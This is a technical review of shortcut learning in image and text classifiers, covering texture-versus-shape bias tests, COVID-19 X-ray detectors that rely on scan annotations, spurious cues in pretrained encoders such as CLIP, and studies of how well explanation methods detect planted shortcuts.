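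The original paper contains some evidence for the background objection. As a control, Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, and the networks' texture bias was weaker. The control doesn't isolate the background, because a filled silhouette also lacks the contours inside the object.

The objection to the icons is harder to judge, because Burgert and colleagues didn't repeat the conflict test with written names. Geirhos and colleagues asked a separate group to ignore the shapes and choose the texture, and these people still mostly answered by shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from the same data that this group named the texture correctly only 14.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 6.25 per cent. The group may have answered by shape because many of the textures were unrecognisable to people, rather than because of a very strong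 preference for shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* when they showed people example pictures and then asked them to name both cues. Participants recognised 78 per cent of the shapes and 42 per cent of the textures. The 95.9 per cent therefore reflects both people's preference for shape and their difficulty recognising the textures.

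The networks had an advantage here because the style-transfer method uses features from a network trained on ImageNet. Hermann and colleagues point out that the test images were therefore not independent of the models being tested.

Kim and colleagues also criticise the ratio. A network that gets 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right. The standard ResNet-50 in Hermann and colleagues' study matched the shape on 11.7 per cent of the images and the texture on 48.4 per cent, so the ratio ignores the roughly 40 per cent of its answers that matched neither.

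### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues' alternative is to weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy remains. They used 800 ImageNet photographs from 16 categories and four kinds of edit:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the picture into a grid of 3 by 3 patches and shuffled them.
- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a grid of 6 by 6.
- To weaken texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
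- To remove colour, they converted the picture to grey.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from written names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept, in per cent:

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
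| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28 per cent when local shapes were broken up. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe, with more augmentation and a longer schedule, raised the second figure to 62 per cent. The architecture was the same, so this is good evidence that training matters. But the gain may not mean that the network learned to use shape differently, because the modern recipe blanks out random patches of the training pictures, and Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such augmentation may resemble their edits.

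EfficientNet also had an elaborate training recipe and kept only 24 per cent, so better training doesn't always help. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. It differs from the others in its data, objective and architecture, so we can't tell from its score which of these differences was responsible.

A more serious problem with comparing 80 and 28 per cent is that the edits weren't equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a filter with almost the same settings left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling left about 18 per cent of the edge structure. These measures aren't on a common scale, but they suggest the texture edit was much milder. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced accuracy more, though it would also have blurred the shapes.

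Shuffling also creates seams between the patches. As a control, Burgert and colleagues added only the seams to unshuffled pictures. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54.0 per cent on these pictures and 6.9 per cent on shuffled ones, so the seams explain only part of the drop in score. With a 4 by 4 grid, the modern ResNet-50 scored 87.0 per cent on pictures with seams and 83.7 per cent on shuffled ones, so the seams could account for most of its drop.

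The choice of photographs also matters, because most were pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence, and such pictures probably contain several strong cues. Averaged over all 1,000 ImageNet classes, relative accuracy was 62 per cent with weakened texture and 24 per cent with disrupted local shape. Local shape still mattered more, but weakening texture removed more than a third of the accuracy, so the result does not suggest that texture is unimportant.

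### Why the two tests can disagree

Even removing texture perfectly wouldn't show whether a network prefers texture when cues conflict. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each label, with shape worth 1 point and texture worth 2 (the numbers are invented). In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both cues support "cat", which gets 3 points. Without the texture, "cat" still wins by 1 point to 0. On a cat with elephant skin, "elephant" wins by 2 points to 1. This network follows texture in every conflict, but removing the texture from ordinary photographs doesn't reduce its accuracy.

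Removing the watermark from the horse pictures and adding it to other pictures both indicated that the classifier relied on it, so there was no need to choose between the two kinds of test. The tests give different results for texture, since removing it does limited damage, while adding a conflicting texture usually changes the classifier's answer.

Redundant cues can't explain the whole result, however. The invented network would also do well from texture alone, but the standard ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the patches moved, so it evidently needs more than fine surface detail.

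Part of the remaining disagreement is about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues contrast local textures with global shape, and their definition allows a texture to contain small shapes, such as individual bottles. Burgert and colleagues classify such details as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on local structure and much less on the overall outline. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, the standard ResNet-50 lost only 17 per cent of its accuracy when the global arrangement was disrupted.

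The suppression test is therefore good evidence that these networks don't need fine texture to recognise ordinary photographs. It doesn't refute the finding that they usually follow the transferred texture when it conflicts with the shape, and the title "not biased towards texture" is stronger than the measurements support.

### Newer measurements

Kim and colleagues built a different test, in which shape and texture appear in separate pictures. The shape pictures are white contours on black, and the texture pictures are rearranged patches from inside an object. A picture scores 1/r if the network ranks the right label r-th among all its labels. The average score on the shape pictures is the network's sensitivity to shape, S, and the average on the texture pictures is its sensitivity to texture, T. The texture preference is T / (S + T).

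A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images. This seems to support Burgert and colleagues, but shape and texture never conflict within a single image in this test. The test uses ten categories with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten others with distinctive textures, such as strawberries. The balance between S and T therefore depends partly on which categories the researchers picked. They report that adding less distinctive categories gave mixed results, even for networks trained to use shape.

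Kim and colleagues also applied Burgert and colleagues' method to ResNet-50s with different training. They measured a stronger preference for texture in networks trained with augmentation meant to encourage the use of shape, which they take as a failure of the method. This result is a reason for caution, but only three networks had that kind of training, and Kim and colleagues assume that the training worked as intended.

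In *Err on the Side of Texture*, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024) still find a strong texture bias on ordinary photographs. They gave each photograph a texture label, such as "grid" or "fluffy", and found the most common texture for each kind of object. Networks were up to 67 percentage points more accurate on photographs with their object's most common texture than on those with a different one.

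The weakness lies in how they assigned the labels. They compared the network's output for a photograph with its outputs for pictures of pure textures, and used the closest match as the label. If a network mistakes a photograph of a dog for a window screen, for whatever reason, its output will resemble its output for grids. The method labels the photograph "grid", which isn't the usual texture for a dog, and counts the error as evidence of texture bias. People agreed with the labels 61 per cent of the time when choosing among four options, so the labels contain information about texture, but the 67 points can't measure how much the networks rely on it.

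### Using a behavioural test in an audit

A test on edited pictures measures behaviour directly, but it can still give a false alarm, as an attribution map can, because part of the bias it reports may come from its pictures or its scoring. The safeguards take little effort compared with retraining. The testers should check whether people can recognise each cue in the edited pictures, and the report should give the number of answers that match each cue and the number that match neither. If the test removes cues, it should use several strengths of each edit, so that a mild edit to one cue isn't compared with a drastic edit to another.

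The choice of test also depends on how the model could fail in use. If a factory may put an unfamiliar coating on familiar parts, the conflict test is more relevant, because the surface would look like that of a different part. If the factory's camera is likely to go out of focus, the model's performance without fine detail matters more.

Neither test identifies the cause. Doing that still requires changing the data or the learner. Burgert and colleagues began to do this by training the same architecture, with the same simple augmentation, on other kinds of images. The networks relied more on texture for satellite and aerial pictures, and more on colour for several medical datasets. The data and the tasks therefore affect which cues a network uses. In some of these cases the cue is also legitimate. A field or a housing estate seen from above is largely defined by its texture, so a classifier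 that ignored texture would perform worse.

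## COVID-19 chest X-rays: artifacts in the images and in the pretrained model

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available early in the pandemic, so researchers often trained detectors on a small new collection of positive cases combined with a large older collection of negative ones. Any difference between the two collections, such as lettering on the scan, the patient's position or the sharpness of the image, then predicted the diagnosis.

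DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated models that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The Allen School (2021), their department at the University of Washington, describes worst-case confounding, in which all the positives come from one dataset and all the negatives from another. A model can then get every training label right just by recognising the dataset. Janizek points out that the usual corrections fail when dataset and label are perfectly associated. For example, giving extra weight to exceptions doesn't help because the training data contains none.

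### From heatmaps to edited X-rays

Developers had mostly published instructions for building their detectors, not the trained models, and the same instructions can produce different models because training involves randomness. DeGrave and colleagues therefore built a representative detector and hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The models did well on held-back images from their own dataset. The Allen School reports that accuracy fell by half on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals.

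A drop like this suggests a shortcut, but patients elsewhere may also be at a different stage of the disease, which would make the task harder even without one. The researchers therefore looked for the cues directly. Some attribution maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted the diaphragm, the corners of the image, or the markers that label the patient's left or right side.

To check the maps, the researchers used generative adversarial networks, in which one network alters images and another tries to tell the altered images from real ones. After training, the first network could make a negative X-ray look positive, and vice versa. The altered images usually fooled the detectors. DeGrave concludes that the detectors used the features that had changed, and they must have used at least some of them. But the first network can change the lungs and the lettering in the same image, so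 this test can't show which change mattered. The researchers also swapped the text between a positive and a negative X-ray, which is a cleaner test because it leaves the lungs alone. The swap also changed the detectors' performance.

They then trained models on the second dataset, whose images all came from one region and should have been less confounded. Accuracy on outside data dropped by a similar amount. Using images from a single region evidently isn't enough to prevent confounding, perhaps because hospitals within the region still differ, or because very ill patients have their X-rays taken lying down. Drawing positives and negatives from the same hospital would remove the differences between hospitals but not the difference in patients' positions.

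The evidence mostly suggests that the flaw is in the data. Janizek told Physics World that changing the architecture had a limited effect, while collecting better data had a large one. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a similar result from four other chest X-ray collections, where no architecture was consistently robust to a change of dataset.

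The source of the collection also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that test whether one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, is enough to separate positives from negatives. Either property alone was enough in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither was enough in three collections curated by medical professionals, though those three could still contain other shortcuts.

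### Text on the scans and a pretrained model

Many developers with little data start from a pretrained *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a representation. They then fit a small classifier to those numbers. The encoder may have its own flaws. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for such flaws in encoders trained without task labels. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the institute where several of the researchers work.

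One of the encoders was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP (the caption-matching model from the texture tests) trained further on captioned radiology images. To mimic the data available early in the pandemic, Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older negatives from a single hospital (the NIH images) with a GitHub collection of 342 positives and 193 negatives from many sources. They then trained a linear classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations.

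The classifier's accuracy was 88.6 per cent, averaged over positives and negatives. It classified all 45 NIH negatives in the test set correctly but wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives (40 per cent). With so few GitHub images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 59 per cent. The difference between the sources is much more certain. If the ten errors had fallen at random among the 70 negatives, the chance of all ten landing on GitHub images would be about 1 in 120,000.

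To find out what PubMedCLIP treated as similar, the researchers used BiLRP, an extension of the layer-wise relevance propagation that exposed the horse tag. It works in four steps:

1. Measure the similarity of two images by multiplying their representations number by number and adding up the products.
2. For each number in a representation, compute a heatmap that divides it among the regions of its image.
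3. For each pair of regions, one from each image, multiply their two heatmap scores.
4. Add up these products over all the numbers in the representation.

If Φₖ(x) is the k-th number in the representation of image x, the similarity between images x and x′ is Σₖ Φₖ(x)·Φₖ(x′). If Rᵢ(Φₖ(x)) is the heatmap score of region i for that number, the score for region i of x and region j of x′ is Σₖ Rᵢ(Φₖ(x))·Rⱼ(Φₖ(x′)).

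Suppose each representation has only two numbers, 5 and 1 for scan A and 3 and 2 for scan B (the values are invented). The similarity is then 5·3 + 1·2 = 17. The heatmaps attribute 4 of A's 5 to the printed text and 1 to the lungs, and all of B's 3 to its text. The second number comes entirely from the lungs in both scans. Text in both scans therefore contributes 4·3 = 12 of the 17 points, lungs in A paired with text in B contribute 1·3 = 3, and lungs in both scans contribute 1·2 = 2.

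For pairs of scans from COVID-19 patients, BiLRP attributed the similarity between their PubMedCLIP representations to text-like annotations on both scans. This analysis can be done without diagnoses or a record of where the images came from. It also applies directly to the classifier, because the classifier's output is a weighted sum of a new scan's similarities to the training scans, plus a constant.

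In the classifier's heatmaps, evidence against COVID-19 came mostly from annotations in the upper right corner, where the NIH negatives tend to have them. The GitHub negatives had different annotations and so lacked this evidence, which may explain the false alarms.

This account is plausible, but Kauffmann and colleagues report no test in which they erased the text from the X-rays. The GitHub negatives may also have been harder for medical reasons, since a collection assembled for COVID-19 research is likely to include other lung infections.

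The experiment also can't show that the encoder was at fault, because the classifier's training data were badly confounded. All 272 positives came from GitHub, as did only 168 of the 2,720 negatives. Labelling every GitHub image positive and every other image negative would have been right for 94 per cent of these images. Training the same classifier on another encoder's representations would have shown how much PubMedCLIP contributed.

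### Trucks, logos and people holding fish

Kauffmann and colleagues compared four encoders on ordinary photographs: CLIP, SimCLR, Barlow Twins (which learns in a similar way to SimCLR), and a network trained on ImageNet with labels. All were versions of ResNet-50. They used a linear classifier on top of each to distinguish eight kinds of truck or sixteen kinds of fish.

BiLRP indicated that CLIP matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the lower left corner, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched them by the truck. In the fish pictures, all three matched the people holding the fish. The researchers then added the logo to every truck picture. For fish, they kept only pictures with people and balanced the classes, so that a person no longer indicated particular kinds of fish. These are the accuracies in per cent:

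| Encoder | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | Fish | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Trained with labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The truck result is convincing. The logo lowered CLIP's accuracy by only 4.5 points, or 18 of the 400 test pictures, but 55 per cent of its errors with the logo present were "garbage truck" answers, compared with less than 15 per cent for the other encoders. When the ten internal feature maps that responded most to text were removed, accuracy stayed at 85.0 per cent with or without the logo. Adding the cue and disabling the part of the network that detects it therefore led to the same conclusion.

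The fish result is weaker. SimCLR also scored only 78.4 per cent on fish pictures without people, so people in the picture can't explain its whole drop. Barlow Twins did show the expected difference, scoring 81.1 per cent on pictures without people and 75.6 per cent on pictures with them. For both encoders, more than 70 per cent of the errors on pictures with people were misclassifications as one of the six fish that people most often hold in the training pictures, compared with 55.4 per cent for the network trained with labels.

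### A better resizing method and a worse detector

In another experiment, Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple defect detector, D2Neighbors, for photographs of factory products such as bottles, capsules and pieces of wood. It learns only from pictures of products without defects. It scores each new picture by roughly its squared pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training pictures, and flags the picture as defective if it is too different from them.

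The detector missed 4 per cent of the defects when the pictures were first shrunk with a crude method that keeps some pixels and drops the rest, which leaves a lot of grainy detail. With a better method that smooths the picture as it shrinks, it missed 26 per cent. Heatmaps had already indicated that some of each score came from fine grain in irrelevant places, such as the stripes in wood. Smoothing removed the grain, so every score fell and more defects stayed below the alarm threshold. A new threshold might have caught some of them, but a factory that had just improved its images would have had little reason to set one.

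The researchers also varied the power to which the detector raises each pixel difference. One pixel that differs by 1 and a hundred pixels that each differ by 0.1 count equally when the differences are squared. With the first power, the hundred small differences count ten times as much as the large one, and with the fourth power only a hundredth as much. A higher power should therefore make widespread grain matter less. The table shows F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls with both missed defects and false alarms:

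| Power | Crude resizing | Smooth resizing | Smooth resizing, with a blur built into the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 |

### How much of the blame belongs to the learning method

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these shortcuts come less from the data than from the learning method. Their evidence for this differs in quality.

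The defect detectors provide the cleanest comparison. The three versions in the table learned from the same pictures and differed only in the power, so the power changed how much they lost. The built-in blur, which is also part of the learner, prevented nearly all of the loss. The training pictures contain no defects, so the grain can't be associated with a "defective" label. The grain is therefore not a shortcut in the usual sense, and an artifact in the labels can't have caused the loss.

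Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, give a mathematical reason why more data wouldn't help a close relative of D2Neighbors called kernel density estimation. In pictures with many pixels, the distances from a new picture x to the training pictures are all nearly equal. The anomaly score is then approximately

‖x − x̄‖² + constant,

where x̄ is the average training picture. The stripes on any single piece of wood differ from the average of many pieces, so sound wood contributes heavily to the score however many pictures the detector has seen.

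Comparing CLIP with SimCLR can't show whether CLIP learned to read logos because of its training data or its objective, since the models differ in both. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the web, while the usual SimCLR and Barlow Twins models learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million images without captions.

The network trained on ImageNet with labels is a better comparison for SimCLR and Barlow Twins, because all three share an architecture and a set of pictures. The labelled network mostly ignored the people and matched the fish, which suggests that the training method matters. But its labels included the same sixteen fish, so it had already been trained on the task. The researchers attribute the other two encoders' focus on people to random cropping, since a person in the centre is often enough to match two crops of the same picture. They didn't test this by varying the cropping,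 whereas Hermann and colleagues did so for texture.

A better experiment for CLIP is to keep the training method fixed and change the data. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned web pictures. More than half of the pictures contain text, and about 15 per cent of caption words also appear in the picture, or 30 per cent if near-matches count. The researchers trained CLIP models with the same settings on subsets of three million pairs. Models trained only on pictures with text were better at matching a picture of a word to that word than models trained on pictures without text, but much worse at recognising objects. For one architecture, their ImageNet accuracy was 7.1 per cent, against 22.8 per cent for the models trained without text.

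Lin and colleagues also trained a larger model on 107 million image-text pairs whose images had no detected text. The model's average similarity score between a word and a picture of that word was 0.163, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.268 for a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs.

The training data are more responsible for CLIP's reliance on text in images than Kauffmann and colleagues acknowledge. They explain that text helps CLIP match images to captions, but it helps only because captions so often repeat that text. The training objective also matters, since a method that doesn't use captions gains nothing from this repetition.

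A flaw in one model can also spread to others through the data. LAION-2B's creators used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that it scored as poor matches. Lin and colleagues found that erasing the text from pictures lowered CLIP's average score from 0.336 to 0.297, while erasing similar areas elsewhere lowered it only to 0.326. The filter therefore tended to keep captions that repeat the text in the picture, and OpenCLIP, a model trained on the filtered data, had an even higher word similarity of 0.368.

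### Comparing a model with one trained on balanced data

Some cues are invisible to people. For example, a network can often tell a patient's sex from an X-ray without any marker that a doctor would notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou et al., 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method for finding such cues. It compares the model under audit with two reference models, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to predict the sensitive attribute, here sex.

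In their chest X-ray experiment, the task was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. The audited model learned from 10,000 images in which 99.5 per cent of the patients with effusion were women and 99.5 per cent of those without it were men. The balanced model learned from the same number of images, divided equally among the four combinations. OSCAR then takes three steps:

1. Divide each heatmap into regions, rank them by importance, and take each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one ranking for each model.
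2. Use a straight-line fit to predict the audited model's ranking from the balanced model's, and do the same for the sex model's ranking.
3. Correlate what the two fits leave unexplained.

A high correlation means that where the audited model's heatmaps differ from the balanced model's, they resemble those of a model that predicts sex. The correlation was 0.91 for a ResNet-50 with a 16 by 16 grid. As the researchers included more women without effusion and more men with it, the correlation fell towards zero and worst-group accuracy rose. The architecture and the number of images stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the imbalance caused the shortcut.

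Achara and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect sex from the models' internal activations. The area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.924 for the audited ResNet-50 and 0.909 for the balanced one. The balanced model relied on sex much less, even though its activations contained almost as much information about sex. Finding a cue inside a pretrained encoder is therefore a reason to test whether the classifiers built on it rely on that cue, but not proof that they do.

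OSCAR is better at finding this shortcut than at repairing it. Reducing the influence of the regions it identified raised the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on X-rays only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent, and slightly lowered another network's. The method needs aligned images, labels for the suspected attribute, enough data to train a balanced model, and sound heatmaps, although worst-group accuracy provides a check that doesn't depend on the heatmaps.

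### When the artifact comes with the pretrained model

A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool may be two or three steps removed from some of the tool's training data. PubMedCLIP was fine-tuned from CLIP on public radiology images, but OpenAI hasn't released the 400 million image-caption pairs used to train CLIP, so neither the hospital nor the tool's developer can count how often captions repeated the text in the pictures. They can audit the data used for the final classifier, but even a weak association between text and diagnosis in that data may do more harm than it seems, because the classifier has little else to use if the encoder represents text strongly and disease weakly.

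Pretrained models other than CLIP also have this problem. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pretrained models for tissue images, several of which grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. Many products can share one encoder, and Kauffmann and colleagues argue for repairing it at the source, because otherwise every developer has to repair the same flaw for each task. That repair requires access to the encoder's weights and someone willing to release a new version.

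Developers without access to the encoder can still adjust the classifier. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) treats a shortcut as a calibration problem, in which the model is overconfident for patients with the cue and underconfident for those without it. Its corrections leave the encoder unchanged. They outperformed the alternatives in tests on collapsed lungs, where the shortcut is a chest drain, but developers can only correct for a cue they know about.

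Regulators face the same difficulty. According to *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026), the EU AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidelines and US oversight of medical devices all stress robustness and transparency. A developer can't be fully transparent about pretraining data it has never seen, so regulators have to rely more on tests of the finished product.

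The developer can run simple tests, such as covering the text on the scans to see whether the diagnoses change, or fitting the same classifier to a different encoder. It should repeat the evaluation after any change to the image processing, even one that improves the pictures. Most importantly, it should report false alarms separately for each source, using negatives from the same hospitals and machines as the positives. The problem did not show in Kauffmann and colleagues' overall score of 88.6 per cent because nearly two thirds of the test negatives came from the easy source. A regulator should also ask for far more than 25 negatives from the difficult source, since measuring a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent to within 5 points takes about 400.

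## Planted shortcuts: how often explanations miss them or report false ones

The heatmaps of the COVID-19 detectors highlighted printed text, but researchers couldn't count how often the heatmaps were wrong because nobody knew beforehand what the detectors relied on. Researchers can count such errors by planting a shortcut. They add a known cue to one class of training examples, then train one model on the altered data and another on clean data. They add the cue to new examples to confirm that only the first model relies on it. Then they run the explanation method on both models and count how often it misses the cue in the first or falsely reports it in the second.

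An explanation counts as correct here if it marks what the model uses, even if that isn't what determines the label. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) makes the same distinction.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They ask whether explanations would reveal the problem.

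The experiments used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of bone development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted cues were a small tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each cue appeared in only one class, which for the hands was "pre-puberty".

A *spurious score* was used to confirm that a model relied on a cue. The score was the share of pictures that switched to the cue's class when the cue was added, counting only pictures without the cue that the model had first assigned to another class. A model counted as relying on the cue if its score was above 0.85, and as clean if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

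These cut-offs exclude every model in between, and many natural shortcuts probably fall in that range. For example, when Ravuru and Srivastava removed word overlap from sentence pairs, BERT's probability for the label associated with overlap fell by at most 15 points. Planted shortcuts are therefore easy cases, and a method that misses them will probably miss weaker ones too.

### Heatmaps that mark the cue for both models

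Adebayo and colleagues scored heatmaps by structural similarity, which measures how alike two images look and equals 1 for identical images. They describe 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They made three comparisons:

- **Known cue.** On a picture with the cue, they compared the shortcut model's heatmap with an ideal one that marks only the cue. High similarity means that the method finds the cue.
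- **Unknown cue.** On a picture without the cue, they compared the shortcut model's heatmap with the clean model's. High similarity means that someone who has only ordinary pictures gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** On a picture with the cue, they compared the clean model's heatmap with the shortcut model's, and also with the ideal one. High similarity means that the clean model seems to rely on the cue.

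They tested four methods. The input gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the picture. Integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation passes only positive signals backwards through the network. The table shows how closely each method's heatmaps of the hand X-rays matched the ideal one:

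| Method | Tag, shortcut model | Tag, clean model | Blur, shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag for the model that used it but largely missed the blur. They also marked the tag for the clean model, though less strongly. This difference between the two models almost disappeared on the dog photographs. The input gradient's heatmaps were closer to the ideal for the clean model (0.76) than for the shortcut model (0.71).

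Guided backpropagation found the tag best and also gave the strongest false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues review earlier work showing that methods of this type hardly depend on the weights in a network's upper layers. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps may therefore mark anything with sharp edges, whether or not the model uses it.

The results for unknown cues are harder to interpret. On pictures without the tag, three of the four methods produced heatmaps with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 between the shortcut model and the clean one. By the researchers' own definition, such a low value should count in the methods' favor, because the heatmaps differ. The researchers still conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown tag. They may well be right, since an engineer usually has no second model to compare with. Two clean models trained from different random seeds might also differ just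 as much, so the measure can't show whether the tag caused the difference.

### Concepts and training examples

The second kind of explanation was TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses. The user trains a linear probe on pictures with and without the concept. The probe gives a direction in the activations, and TCAV measures how the class score changes with a small step in that direction.

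For the hand X-rays, the researchers used TCAV to test for the planted cues and for the joints and bones that a radiologist would inspect. When they tested for the planted cues, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but did poorly at detecting the blur. It was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only for the joints and bones, they found no significant difference between the shortcut models and the clean ones.

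Finding concepts automatically did not reliably solve this problem in the researchers' trial. They tried ACE, which cuts pictures into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the pictures and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The third kind ranked training examples using influence functions, which estimate how much the model's loss on a test picture would change if a training example had more weight. When the test picture contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training pictures also contained it for shortcut models than for clean ones. This worked for all three cues, including the blur. But the user must choose a test picture that contains the cue and then notice what the top-ranked pictures have in common. A common quality score for such rankings is the share of top-ranked examples from the test picture's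 class. This score was also higher for shortcut models, so it could make a faulty model look more trustworthy.

### Two hundred reviewers

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to review dog-breed classifiers and rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend each one for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group to expect possible spurious cues and didn't tell the other. These are the median ratings:

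| Explanation | Not told: clean model | Not told: shortcut model | Told: clean model | Told: shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who were warned and saw concept scores rated the shortcut model below the midpoint. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for people who don't know what to look for.

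Heatmaps and concept scores evidently gave people some information, even without a warning. Unwarned people who saw either one rated the shortcut model a point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two the same. The information wasn't enough to make them reject the shortcut model, though, and an undecided reviewer may well let a faulty model pass.

### Nonsense words in film reviews

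In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews and online comments. In one version, they added two invented words to the training texts. The order of the words determined the label when both appeared, but a text with only one of them kept its original label. A model therefore had to use both words and their order.

Models trained with the planted shortcuts correctly labelled at least 99.7 per cent of new texts containing them. Models trained on the original data scored 50 per cent on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the correct label.

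The researchers then ranked the words in each text by importance and calculated *precision*, the share of shortcut words among the top k, where k is the number of words in the shortcut. Filippova and Ebert (2022), two of the researchers, report these results for the ordered pair and a BERT model in a blog post of the same title:

| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| Gradient length | 1.00 |
| LIME | 0.78 |
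| Integrated gradients | 0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 |

LIME hides random words many times and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the output. Gradient length and gradient times input both start from the same gradient, a list of numbers for each word. Gradient length squares the numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. Gradient times input multiplies them by the numbers that represent the word and adds up the products, so positive and negative terms can cancel. A developer who used only gradient times input would often overlook a shortcut that completely determined the answer.

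Gradient length isn't always the best choice. Filippova and Ebert warn that a method that works well for one model may not work for another, and that text length also matters. All the methods found single-word shortcuts easily. The precision score counts only misses, so a perfect 1.00 doesn't show how often the method would falsely report a shortcut in a clean model.

### Information that people can't see

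Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion about unknown cues. They first show that the similarity measures can't be used to identify a useless explanation. They made ideal heatmaps, which always marked what a model used, and heatmaps of pure noise. On the known-cue measure, the ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965. On the other two measures, the two kinds of heatmap scored nearly the same.

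Their alternative is to train a classifier to tell from an explanation whether the model uses a shortcut. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and the score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations of the other 60 models. Guessing would give 0.5, and the noise heatmaps scored 0.512.

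Real explanations did better. On one dataset, heatmaps scored between 0.72 and 0.83 and training-example rankings between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the cue. On the other dataset, heatmaps scored at least 0.987. They scored almost as high there on pictures that lacked the cue and came from unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual.

Cardozo and colleagues show that explanations can contain information about a shortcut even when the cue isn't in the picture, but not that an auditor could use that information to find an unknown cue. Their classifier learned from 70 models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect in new models. An auditor who could train those 70 models would already know which cue to test for. A stronger experiment would train the classifier on some cues and test it on others.

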